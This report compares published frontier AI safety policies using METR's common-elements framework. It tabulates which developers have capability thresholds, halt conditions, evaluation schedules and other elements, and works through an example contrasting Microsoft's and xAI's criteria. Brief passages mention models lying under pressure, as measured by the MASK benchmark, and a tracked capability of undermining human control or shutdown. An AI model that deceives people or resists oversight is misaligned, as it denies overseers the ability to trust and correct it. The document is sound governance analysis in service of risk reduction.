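# Common-elements comparisons of frontier AI safety policies across developers

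## Frontier safety policies and METR's first comparisons of them

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, known as frontier models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by December 2025. The policies vary widely in both content and title, with titles including Preparedness Framework, AGI Readiness Policy and Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

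METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and advises developers on frontier safety policies, has been comparing these policies since August 2024. It checks each policy for the same components, which it calls common elements, such as an explanation of how the company will protect a model from theft or when it will stop developing one. The first comparisons covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers twelve companies, including xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from September 2026, still cites that edition.

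### The if-then logic

Most of these policies are based on a conditional promise. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer adds safeguards, and stops if they fall short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments" and gives the example of a developer committing to stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

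The test is called an evaluation. METR explains that for biological weapons, this can mean designing questions with biologists and comparing the model's long answers with those of experts. To know what to test for, a developer needs a threat model, a plausible way that a model could lead to severe harm. For example, an amateur might follow a model's step-by-step advice and grow a pathogen. The threat model helps the developer set a capability threshold, the level of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

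Some of those safeguards protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Blocking misuse by ordinary customers therefore achieves little if someone can steal the weights.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when the group was called ARC Evals, uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need (a) very high confidence that no user, inside or outside the company, could get such help from the model, and (b) security strong enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights. A developer that cannot ensure (a) must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot ensure (b) must secure the weights as well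 as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough, because the weights could be stolen even if the model were never released. A developer that ensures both can keep deploying the model, which matters because the same knowledge is useful in medicine.

METR thought existing safeguards would all be inadequate for some imaginable capabilities. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed the development of such a model, a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

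These policies depend on evaluations, and METR conceded in the same document that the science of such evaluations was very new and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. The problem became a practical one in 2025, when, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that the models had crossed a threshold.

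### From a proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September of that year, a week before METR's written proposal, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that Anthropic developed the policy in collaboration with METR. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanks for help with the framing, later put the structure in general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place.

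The proposal listed five elements of a good policy. The policy should state which observations would show that continued scaling (building more capable systems) is unsafe, and what protections the company needs to contain the risk. It should include procedures for catching warning signs early and a commitment to pause if protections cannot keep up. Finally, outsiders should be able to verify that the company keeps its promises, and the company should not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

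METR argued that frontier safety policies could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would halt only if tests found danger. METR saw voluntary commitments as a first step that companies could take on their own and as practice for regulation, but did not expect them to be enough. It expected third parties to compare and criticise the policies in the meantime.

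An escape clause also allowed that a developer might, in some scenarios, continue scaling despite inadequate protections if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) quotes a related exception from Anthropic's first policy. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, the company could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments.

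Outside such emergencies, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews work by Schuett, who noted that the expense of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

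OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The three companies applied the same logic in different ways. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter measures at each higher level. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be deployed, and high or below to be developed further. Google DeepMind set Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations might pose heightened risk.

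At the summit sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. These are voluntary, though *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that legislation in the EU and California increasingly requires such frameworks. Four of the commitments, as METR quotes them, bear on what a policy has to contain. Each company agreed to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models across their lifecycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
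2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
3. explain how it will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks within those thresholds, including changes to a system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased weights;
4. set out what it will do if a model meets or exceeds the thresholds, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all.

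The last of these is a halt condition that covers development as well as deployment. But much depends on how "adequately" is interpreted, and METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices.

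### The two editions of 2024

METR's first comparison appeared in August 2024, three months after the summit, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies that met METR's description. The comparison mentioned a fourth document, from the coding company Magic, in a footnote. METR identified eight components that the three policies shared, and for each it gave a definition, some background and excerpts from the policies. The table lists the eight components beside the names METR gave them in March 2025.

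| Component in 2024 | What METR looked for | Name in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered threat models | Thresholds at which particular capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | Capability thresholds |
| Model weight security | The protection that the weights need at different levels of capability | Unchanged |
| Model deployment mitigations | The measures against unintended use that a model needs at different levels of capability | Unchanged |
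| Conditions for halting development and deployment | A commitment to stop deploying, and if necessary to halt development, if dangerous capabilities emerge before the improved mitigations are ready | Two elements: conditions for halting deployment plans, and conditions for halting development plans |
| Full capability elicitation during evaluations | An intention to test in a way that brings out everything the model can do | Unchanged |
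| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Requirements about when to test: before deployment, during training and after deployment | Unchanged |
| Accountability | Exploratory intentions to seek accountability for evaluations and other practices | Unchanged |
| Updating policies over time | An intention to revise the policy periodically | Unchanged |

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of dangerous knowledge that it still has, and someone may later find a prompt that gets around the refusal. Elicitation can guard against this. Testers can fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops refusing or performs better on the relevant tasks, and they can give it tools such as web search or the ability to run code.

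The definitions differ in how firm a policy's language must be. The definition of halting requires a commitment and that of timing requires requirements to be set, while an intention is enough for elicitation and an exploratory intention is enough for accountability. The excerpts illustrating elicitation differ in firmness too. OpenAI undertook to test versions of its models fine-tuned for the particular misuse in question, with no mitigations in place, while Google DeepMind wrote that it was working to equip its evaluators with state-of-the-art techniques.

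The policies gave numbers for when to evaluate models. Anthropic would evaluate every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Google DeepMind was aiming to evaluate after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI would evaluate after a more than twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. METR wrote that all three frameworks also required tests at regular intervals, which seems generous to OpenAI. In the passage METR quotes, OpenAI promises to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change, but gives no interval.

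The commitments to halt development or deployment also varied. Google DeepMind's passage said that if a model reached evaluation thresholds before mitigations were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The passage METR chose from Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause, with no such alternative.

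METR updated the comparison in November 2024. It covered the same three companies and eight components, with nearly identical definitions. METR expanded the definition of accountability to mention internal governance alongside outside oversight, updated the background on evaluations and added a conclusion. The excerpts changed most, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy in October.

Some of Anthropic's new text was firmer. In the old excerpt on accountability, Anthropic said only that external audits should support verification at a future safety level. In the new one, it promised a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year. Other parts were looser. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, rather than three, would now prompt a comprehensive assessment. The ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically,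 only further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic's policy still had all eight components.

### How eight components became nine

METR's 2024 comparison listed the components that three companies' policies had in common, so all three policies had every component. By March 2025 nine more companies had published policies. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examines whether the nine newer policies also have those components, and records which of the twelve policies contain each one.

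METR introduced the elements as "the same components we previously identified", although there were now nine, and did not explain the change in its introduction. Splitting the halting element makes sense given METR's earlier reasoning. Deploying a dangerous model is unsafe because broad access allows catastrophic misuse, while training it further is unsafe if it is on course to become more capable and its weights are vulnerable to theft. A company can address one danger and ignore the other, and in the March edition METR found some that did.

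METR renamed "covered threat models" because the label didn't match its definition, which had always described capability thresholds. It kept the definition unchanged. A company that names cyberattacks as a threat has a capability threshold only if it also says what level of ability would require new safeguards. METR now lists the threats that each policy covers in a separate table. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

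The two elements on safeguards changed less visibly. In 2024 METR looked for the weight security and deployment mitigations needed "at different levels of AI capabilities". The list that opens the March edition includes only measures to keep unauthorised people from the weights and to prevent unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities, so a company with no thresholds can qualify. The new list is stricter on accountability, at least in its wording. It refers to intentions to implement both internal and external oversight, which the old definition called exploratory.

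METR presents the comparisons as descriptive. The March edition's stated aim is to "provide insight into current practices". On its index page, METR adds that listing a policy does not endorse its substance, and that the example frameworks METR has drafted "do not represent recommendations". But METR also argued in 2023 that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and it offers to help companies write them. It also evaluates models in partnership with some of the same developers. The most recent such evaluation METR lists is of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026.

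The elements also follow the 2023 proposal closely, which is unsurprising because METR had helped with the first policy on the list. The proposal's limits became capability thresholds, its protections became weight security and deployment mitigations, and its demands on evaluation, pausing and accountability also have counterparts. A company without one of the nine elements therefore departs from both a design that METR advocated and the practice of three early adopters.

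## The twelve-company table and the marks of the five companies

METR's table has a row for each of the nine common elements, with the number of policies that contain it and the names of the companies. A reader can quickly see that all twelve companies describe deployment mitigations and that only seven address elicitation, but has to look for Nvidia's name in all nine lists to find out what it left out.

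### How METR assigns a mark

METR searches each policy for passages that fit its definition of an element. It quotes any it finds and names the company in that element's row. These quotations make up most of the December edition. For each element, METR gives the definition and some background, then quotes the companies in turn, usually with page numbers. It also quotes matching rules from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models and from SB 53, California's law on frontier developers.

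Amazon's mark for elicitation is typical. METR lists Amazon under that element and quotes page 3 of its policy, which refers to "maximal capability evaluations" meant to determine the outer bounds of a model's critical capabilities. METR does not list or quote xAI, Nvidia or Cohere under elicitation.

In the December edition, each of the table's 89 marks has at least one quoted passage behind it, and METR never quotes a company under an element without also listing that company in the table. Readers can therefore check any mark against the quotations. Missing marks are harder to check because METR doesn't explain them, and a company that never mentions a subject looks the same in the table as one whose wording fell just short.

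METR describes no scoring rule beyond the definitions. It does not explain how specific a passage has to be or how it treats ambiguous sentences. It also does not mention a second reader who marked the policies independently, which would have shown how often two people disagree. METR concedes in a footnote that it may have overlooked a relevant element in a policy. In another, it notes that companies may have separate policies covering parts of accountability, such as internal governance.

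A single passage can count toward two marks. METR quotes the same sentence from Microsoft, a promise to pause development and deployment, under both halting elements, which seems fair since the sentence mentions both. METR also quotes one xAI commitment, a limit on how often a model may answer forbidden questions, under both capability thresholds and halting deployment, which takes more interpretation.

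The table also drops distinctions that METR makes in its text. In the part on when companies evaluate their models, METR puts Magic, G42 and Microsoft in a separate group because their policies call for intensive testing only once a model approaches frontier performance. In the table, all three have the same mark for evaluation frequency as Anthropic and Amazon.

METR's summary and conclusion are less reliable than the table. The December summary's passage on accountability still refers to "all three policies", a phrase left over from 2024, when METR was comparing three companies. The conclusion describes capability thresholds as a feature of nearly every policy, although three of the twelve have none.

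### The December table by company

The grid below rearranges the December table so that each company has a row. A tick means METR lists the company under that element, and a dash means it does not. The totals count the ticks; METR does not calculate a score for any company.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Weight security | Deployment mitigations | Halting deployment | Halting development | Elicitation | Evaluation frequency | Accountability | Updating | Total |
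|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
| OpenAI | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
| Meta | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
| G42 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
| Microsoft | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
| Amazon | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |
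| Magic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| xAI | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Nvidia | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| Naver | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| Cohere | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| **Companies with the element** | 9 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 89 of 108 |

Of the five companies, only Microsoft has every element. The other four lack the following:

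- Amazon: conditions for halting development.
- xAI: conditions for halting development, elicitation and evaluation frequency.
- Nvidia: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, elicitation and evaluation frequency.
- Cohere: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, elicitation and evaluation frequency.

The five companies together have 32 of a possible 45 marks (71 per cent), while the other seven have 57 of 63 (90 per cent).

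These shares make the weaker policies look stronger than they are, because every policy has deployment mitigations, accountability and an intention to update. Those three elements account for 36 of the 89 marks. On the other six elements, Microsoft has six marks, Amazon five, xAI three, Nvidia two and Cohere one. Cohere's mark is for the security of model weights, which only Naver's policy lacks.

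Companies with equal totals can also have different policies. Nvidia and Naver both have five marks, but they share only the three elements that every company has. Nvidia's other two marks are for weight security and halting development, while Naver's are for halting deployment and evaluation frequency.

Which elements a policy omits matters more than how many, because if-then commitments need thresholds, tests and halt conditions to work together. Cohere's marks are all for safeguards and governance. METR found no capability level in Cohere's policy that would require stronger safeguards, no schedule of tests, and no circumstances in which the company would hold a model back. Nvidia has a mark for pausing development but none for a threshold that would trigger a pause. xAI has thresholds but no marks for elicitation or evaluation frequency, so there is less assurance that its tests would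 catch a model that crosses one.

METR partly explains the low totals of Nvidia and Cohere by noting that both companies' frameworks emphasise domain-specific risks rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risk. Cohere's is about risks to the businesses that use its models, such as malware, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. A company with those concerns has less reason to define the point at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But Cohere also signed the Seoul commitments, which include setting thresholds for severe risks, so its narrower focus doesn't excuse the missing marks.

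### What changed between March and December

The March edition has 84 marks out of 108, five fewer than the December edition. Microsoft had nine marks in both editions, and Amazon had eight in both. In March, xAI had five marks, and Nvidia and Cohere had three each. Outside the five companies, only Meta's total changed, from eight to nine.

Seven marks changed, six of them gains and one a loss, which gives the net gain of five. The last column of the table below shows whether the company revised its policy between the two editions, according to METR's index of published policies.

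| Company | Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Revised in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Halting deployment | – | ✓ | Yes |
| xAI | Accountability | – | ✓ | Yes |
| xAI | Evaluation frequency | ✓ | – | Yes |
| Nvidia | Halting development | – | ✓ | No revision recorded |
| Nvidia | Accountability | – | ✓ | No revision recorded |
| Cohere | Deployment mitigations | – | ✓ | No revision recorded |
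| Meta | Evaluation frequency | – | ✓ | No revision recorded |

In December 2025, METR's index gave a "last updated" date for only four policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. For Nvidia, Cohere and Meta it gave only a publication date, which suggests that their policies had not been updated. Quotations in the December edition support this for Cohere, whose text still describes the policy as the "first published version", and for Meta, whose text still describes it as the first iteration. For Nvidia the index is the only evidence, and a company can edit a file without announcing it.

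If the index is right, four of the seven changes came from METR reading the same text differently. METR does not list or explain the changed marks. It may have noticed passages it had missed in March, or it may have marked more generously. Either way, Nvidia's rise from three marks to five is not evidence that Nvidia strengthened its policy during 2025.

Three companies also revised their policies without gaining or losing a mark. OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with a second version, Google DeepMind went from version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.0, and Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. xAI is the only company whose marks and policy both changed. For most companies, then, whether the total changed is a poor guide to whether the policy did.

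### Which versions METR read, and what has replaced them

METR published the December edition on 9 December 2025. METR's home page still directed readers to the twelve-company comparison in late August 2026, although several of the policies in the table were out of date by then.

The December edition gives version numbers only for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and identifies the other nine policies by title. The next table lists the versions for the five companies. Its last column gives the newest confirmed version and, where the evidence is METR's index, the date of the listing.

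| Company | Title | March edition | December edition | Newest confirmed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; since December 2025, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Draft of 20 February 2025 | Version of 20 August 2025 | Version effective 30 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Version of 8 February 2025 | Same | Same, listed in March 2026 |
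| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Version of February 2025 | Same | Same, listed in December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Version published by March 2025 | Same | Same, listed in December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Version of February 2025 | Same | Same, listed in December 2025 |

#### xAI

xAI has revised its policy far more than the other four. The earliest draft from xAI (2025) has the date 10 February 2025 in its file name. METR read a second one for the March edition, xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of 20 February. It was visibly unfinished. Where thresholds should have stood, xAI had put "X%" with an example figure beside it, and it intended to choose the real ones in a future version. The company promised an update within three months. It took six.

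xAI's finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025. Its wording matches the passages in METR's December edition, so METR based xAI's six marks on this version. xAI replaced the document three weeks after METR published those marks.

The replacement, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 30 December 2025. xAI says it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and adopts that law's definition of catastrophic risk. Much of the text is old. All the passages METR had quoted in support of xAI's marks reappear almost word for word, with a few additions, such as a mention of encrypting model weights. xAI would probably have kept its six marks if METR had assessed the new version.

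The same can't be assumed of the next version, because xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June 2026, is a much heavier rewrite. It uses vocabulary from the EU's Code of Practice and replaces the earlier versions' two broad risk categories, malicious use and loss of control, with four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

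xAI's policy now includes some text on two of the three elements that it lacked in December. xAI promises to do a full risk assessment at least once a year and to proceed with developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. But it has removed its numerical acceptance criteria, the measured results that a model had to achieve before release. METR had based the mark for halting deployment on those numbers. METR has published no marks for this version, and xAI's total of six applies to a policy that the company has since replaced twice.

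The company has also changed its public name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was calling it SpaceXAI by 8 July 2026, when the company released its Grok 4.5 model, but the framework that took effect a week earlier still names xAI LLC.

#### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere

Both of METR's editions appear to rely on the same texts for these four companies. The December 2025 index records no update to any of those texts, and the passages on thresholds that METR quoted from Microsoft and Amazon in March appear unchanged in the December edition.

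Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework dates from 8 February 2025. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* reproduces METR's index from 20 March 2026, which still lists that version as the company's policy. Microsoft therefore seems to have kept its text for at least thirteen months, and its nine marks still described the listed policy in spring 2026.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is almost as old. The file that METR linked in March 2025 has "2-7-final-2-9" in its name, which suggests that Amazon finished it between 7 and 9 February. Cohere's file name contains "february-2025". Nvidia's has no date, but the company had published its Frontier AI Risk Assessment by the March edition.

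The 2025 texts may no longer be in force. Amazon committed to revisiting its framework at least annually, so a review was due by February 2026, and Microsoft planned to discuss improvements every six months. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material modification within 30 days. A review may not lead to a revision, but the marks for Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere are best read as describing their policies as of December 2025.

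Other parts of the table are also out of date. It uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while a later copy of METR's index lists version 3.4, the fifth new version since 2.2. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It added that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, as xAI's June text does.

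### Who is missing from the table

The table covers only companies that have published a policy. Twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments appear in it. Six more, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no policy by December 2025. METR's December edition mentions in a footnote that the other two, IBM and Samsung, have published "similar documents", but does not mark them.

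The table leaves out the six signatories with no policy, which raises the overall share of marks. The twelve companies in it have 82 per cent of the possible marks. If the other six were counted as having none of the nine elements, the share would fall to 55 per cent, and Cohere, last in the table with four marks, would rank above six of the eighteen companies.

In December 2025, more than a year and a half after the Seoul summit, METR listed six companies, including Zhipu AI and Mistral AI, that had not published the framework that signatories had agreed to produce. Any of them could have published one since.

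## Capability thresholds and the evaluations that test them

Capability thresholds are the "if" in an if-then commitment. To meet METR's definition of one, a company has to:

1. name a capability, and the level of it that matters;
2. explain that a model at that level could cause severe harm;
3. commit to new safeguards once a model reaches that level.

The industry's definition is slightly looser. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes thresholds that trigger additional scrutiny, safeguards or both. Under that definition alone, a company could respond to a dangerous capability with only further tests, but the Forum also expects additional safeguards when a system could enable serious harm without them.

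### Thresholds, threat models and acceptance criteria

For attacks on a power grid, the threat model might be that criminals use an AI model to find a way into the grid's control systems. The threshold would be a level of skill in the AI model, such as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities for someone with little training. METR's table of threat models has an entry for each of the twelve companies, including the three that have no thresholds.

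A capability threshold concerns what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines thresholds as the capability levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". xAI's limits on how often a model may answer forbidden questions or lie are instead acceptance criteria, which concern how the model behaves.

A developer has to strengthen its safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but has to improve the result before release when a model fails an acceptance criterion. A model can cross a threshold while meeting every acceptance criterion, which is why xAI's policy is hard to classify.

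The table below applies METR's definition to the policies that METR marked in December 2025.

| Company | Names a capability level | Ties it to severe harm | Commits to new safeguards at that level | METR's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | ✓ |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | ✓ |
| xAI | Only by implication, for cyberattacks | Yes | No | ✓ |
| Nvidia | No level that METR quotes | Lists some severe risks | No commitment that METR quotes | – |
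| Cohere | No level that METR quotes | Mostly lists risks to businesses | No commitment that METR quotes | – |

### Microsoft's four levels

METR based its marks for Microsoft on the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyberoperations; and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. Microsoft grades a model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. The next table paraphrases the CBRN levels METR quotes and adds what Microsoft must do at each. "Uplift" means help beyond what a person could get without the model.

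| Level | What the model does | What Microsoft must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not respond to questions about developing and delivering CBRN weapons, or gives only public information | Apply appropriate safeguards; it may then deploy the model |
| Medium | Gives some help to an expert, with PhD-level education in a related field, who is developing a known threat | The same |
| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing and delivering a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a STEM education, developing and delivering a known one | Review the model further and apply safety and security mitigations before deployment |
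| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person developing and delivering a known one | The same, with the highest level of security |

Microsoft's rating of a model depends on how skilled the user is, how novel the weapon is and how much the model helps. The most important threshold is between medium and high, because Microsoft's extra obligations begin at high. Microsoft must then bring the rating back down to low or medium.

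Microsoft's levels are qualitative, which it argues gives it flexibility while the science of assessing frontier risk is still young. But the grades depend heavily on how assessors interpret words such as "some" and "meaningful", so two careful assessors could grade the same model differently.

Microsoft replaced this text in February 2026, but a copy of METR's index from 20 March still listed the old version, so Microsoft's nine marks describe the old policy. The replacement, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), keeps the four grades and adds two tracked capabilities. Loss of control is a model's ability to undermine human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct it or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is a model's ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically and at scale.

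### Amazon's three critical thresholds

Amazon sets a single critical threshold in each of three domains and commits to applying safeguards when a model crosses one. METR quotes all three thresholds, and the table lists them beside the closest Microsoft levels.

| Domain | Amazon's critical threshold | Closest level at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon | High or critical, depending on the non-expert's skill |
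| Cyberattacks | Enough help for someone with roughly undergraduate-level knowledge to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | High |
| AI research | Doing all the work of researching, developing and deploying severely risky frontier models, with no need for human researchers | Critical |

Amazon's thresholds satisfy METR's definition, but two of them do not clearly cover some models that Microsoft would treat as high risk. Amazon's CBRN threshold, for example, covers only help to non-experts. Microsoft would rate a model high or critical if it gave a trained virologist meaningful help in creating and delivering a new pathogen, but Amazon's threshold would not clearly apply.

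Developers' thresholds differ more for AI research. A model reaches Microsoft's high level for autonomy if it can complete a range of general tasks that would each take a person several days, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Amazon's threshold requires full automation, so a model could do most of an AI company's programming without reaching it.

A policy can include a threshold but set it too high to be of much use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) makes this criticism of Meta's trigger for mitigation.

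Both companies also measure uplift against a baseline that changes over time. Amazon asks what a model adds to publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. Microsoft asks what it adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download. As those public models improve, a new model with the same abilities provides less uplift, so the threshold effectively rises. OpenAI avoids this for biological and chemical threats by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

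There is a reasonable argument for a moving baseline, because withholding a model does little good if anyone can download an equally capable one. But developers could then release a series of models that together provide severe uplift, even though each adds only slightly to what was already public.

### How Nvidia and Cohere classify risk

According to METR's summary, Nvidia sorts models into risk categories based on their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. A very capable model with a narrow purpose could therefore be in a lower category than a weaker model that acts on its own.

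Nvidia lists potential frontier risks, including cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and persuasion and manipulation. METR did not find a level of ability in any of these areas that would by itself require new safeguards. Since capability affects the category, Nvidia is closer to having a threshold than Cohere is.

Cohere sorts its risks, which are mostly business-related, by type of harm: malicious use and harmful outputs. Many of these harms don't require a particular level of capability. A weak model can write insecure code, for example, and may well write more of it than a strong one. Capability thresholds would do little about such harms, but without thresholds Cohere has no stated point at which a more capable model would need stronger protection.

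### Does xAI have a capability threshold?

The version of xAI's policy that METR marked, from August 2025, contains two numerical criteria, both of which METR quotes in its part on capability thresholds:

- **Restricted questions.** xAI developed an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with the biosecurity group SecureBio. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.
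- **Dishonesty.** The MASK benchmark compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2, so one that lied in 49 out of 100 tests would pass.

xAI uses both as conditions for deployment. Neither measures how dangerous a model's abilities are. The first measures how readily a model answers restricted questions, and the second how readily it lies. A model that knew nothing about biology could meet the first criterion by declining to answer, and so could one that knew more than most virologists.

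#### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model that could guide a science graduate through making and releasing a known pathogen. The model has learned to refuse dangerous requests and answers only 3 in 100 restricted questions.

Under Microsoft's scheme, testers would try to measure the model's best performance, for example by fine-tuning it on the relevant tasks. If they found that it gave meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person carrying out a known threat, they would rate the risk high. Microsoft would then have to review the model, add safety and security mitigations, and retest it until the rating fell to low or medium. The model's tendency to refuse would count at that later stage, as a mitigation.

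Under xAI's scheme, the model meets the criterion because its answer rate of 3 per cent is below the 5 per cent limit. The result triggers no new safeguards.

A second model might know only what is in public sources but answer 10 in 100 restricted questions. Microsoft would grade it low, but it would fail xAI's test.

| Invented model | Microsoft's grade before mitigations | xAI's limit of 1 in 20 |
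|---|---|---|
| Highly capable in biology, answers 3 in 100 | High | Met |
| Knows only public information, answers 10 in 100 | Low | Not met |

The two schemes rank the models in opposite orders, and Microsoft's order makes more sense. A 3 per cent answer rate gives little protection against a persistent user. If every attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the probability of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 50 per cent after 23 attempts and 95 per cent after 100. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who finds a wording that works can reuse it. The first model could give a persistent user a missing step in making a weapon, while the second would give only public information.

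#### The case for METR's mark

METR defines a threshold by what it measures and what follows from crossing it, whatever the company calls it. In xAI's favour, the company does call its numbers "thresholds", and METR quotes an opening passage in which xAI refers to "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that it "may utilize".

xAI reports that, according to independent assessments, its models remain less capable than a human professional at offensive cyber tasks. It therefore relies on its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse for cyberattacks, and promises to reassess the risk in future releases. This implies that refusals alone might not be enough once a model exceeds a human professional's skill, but xAI doesn't commit to doing anything when a model reaches that level.

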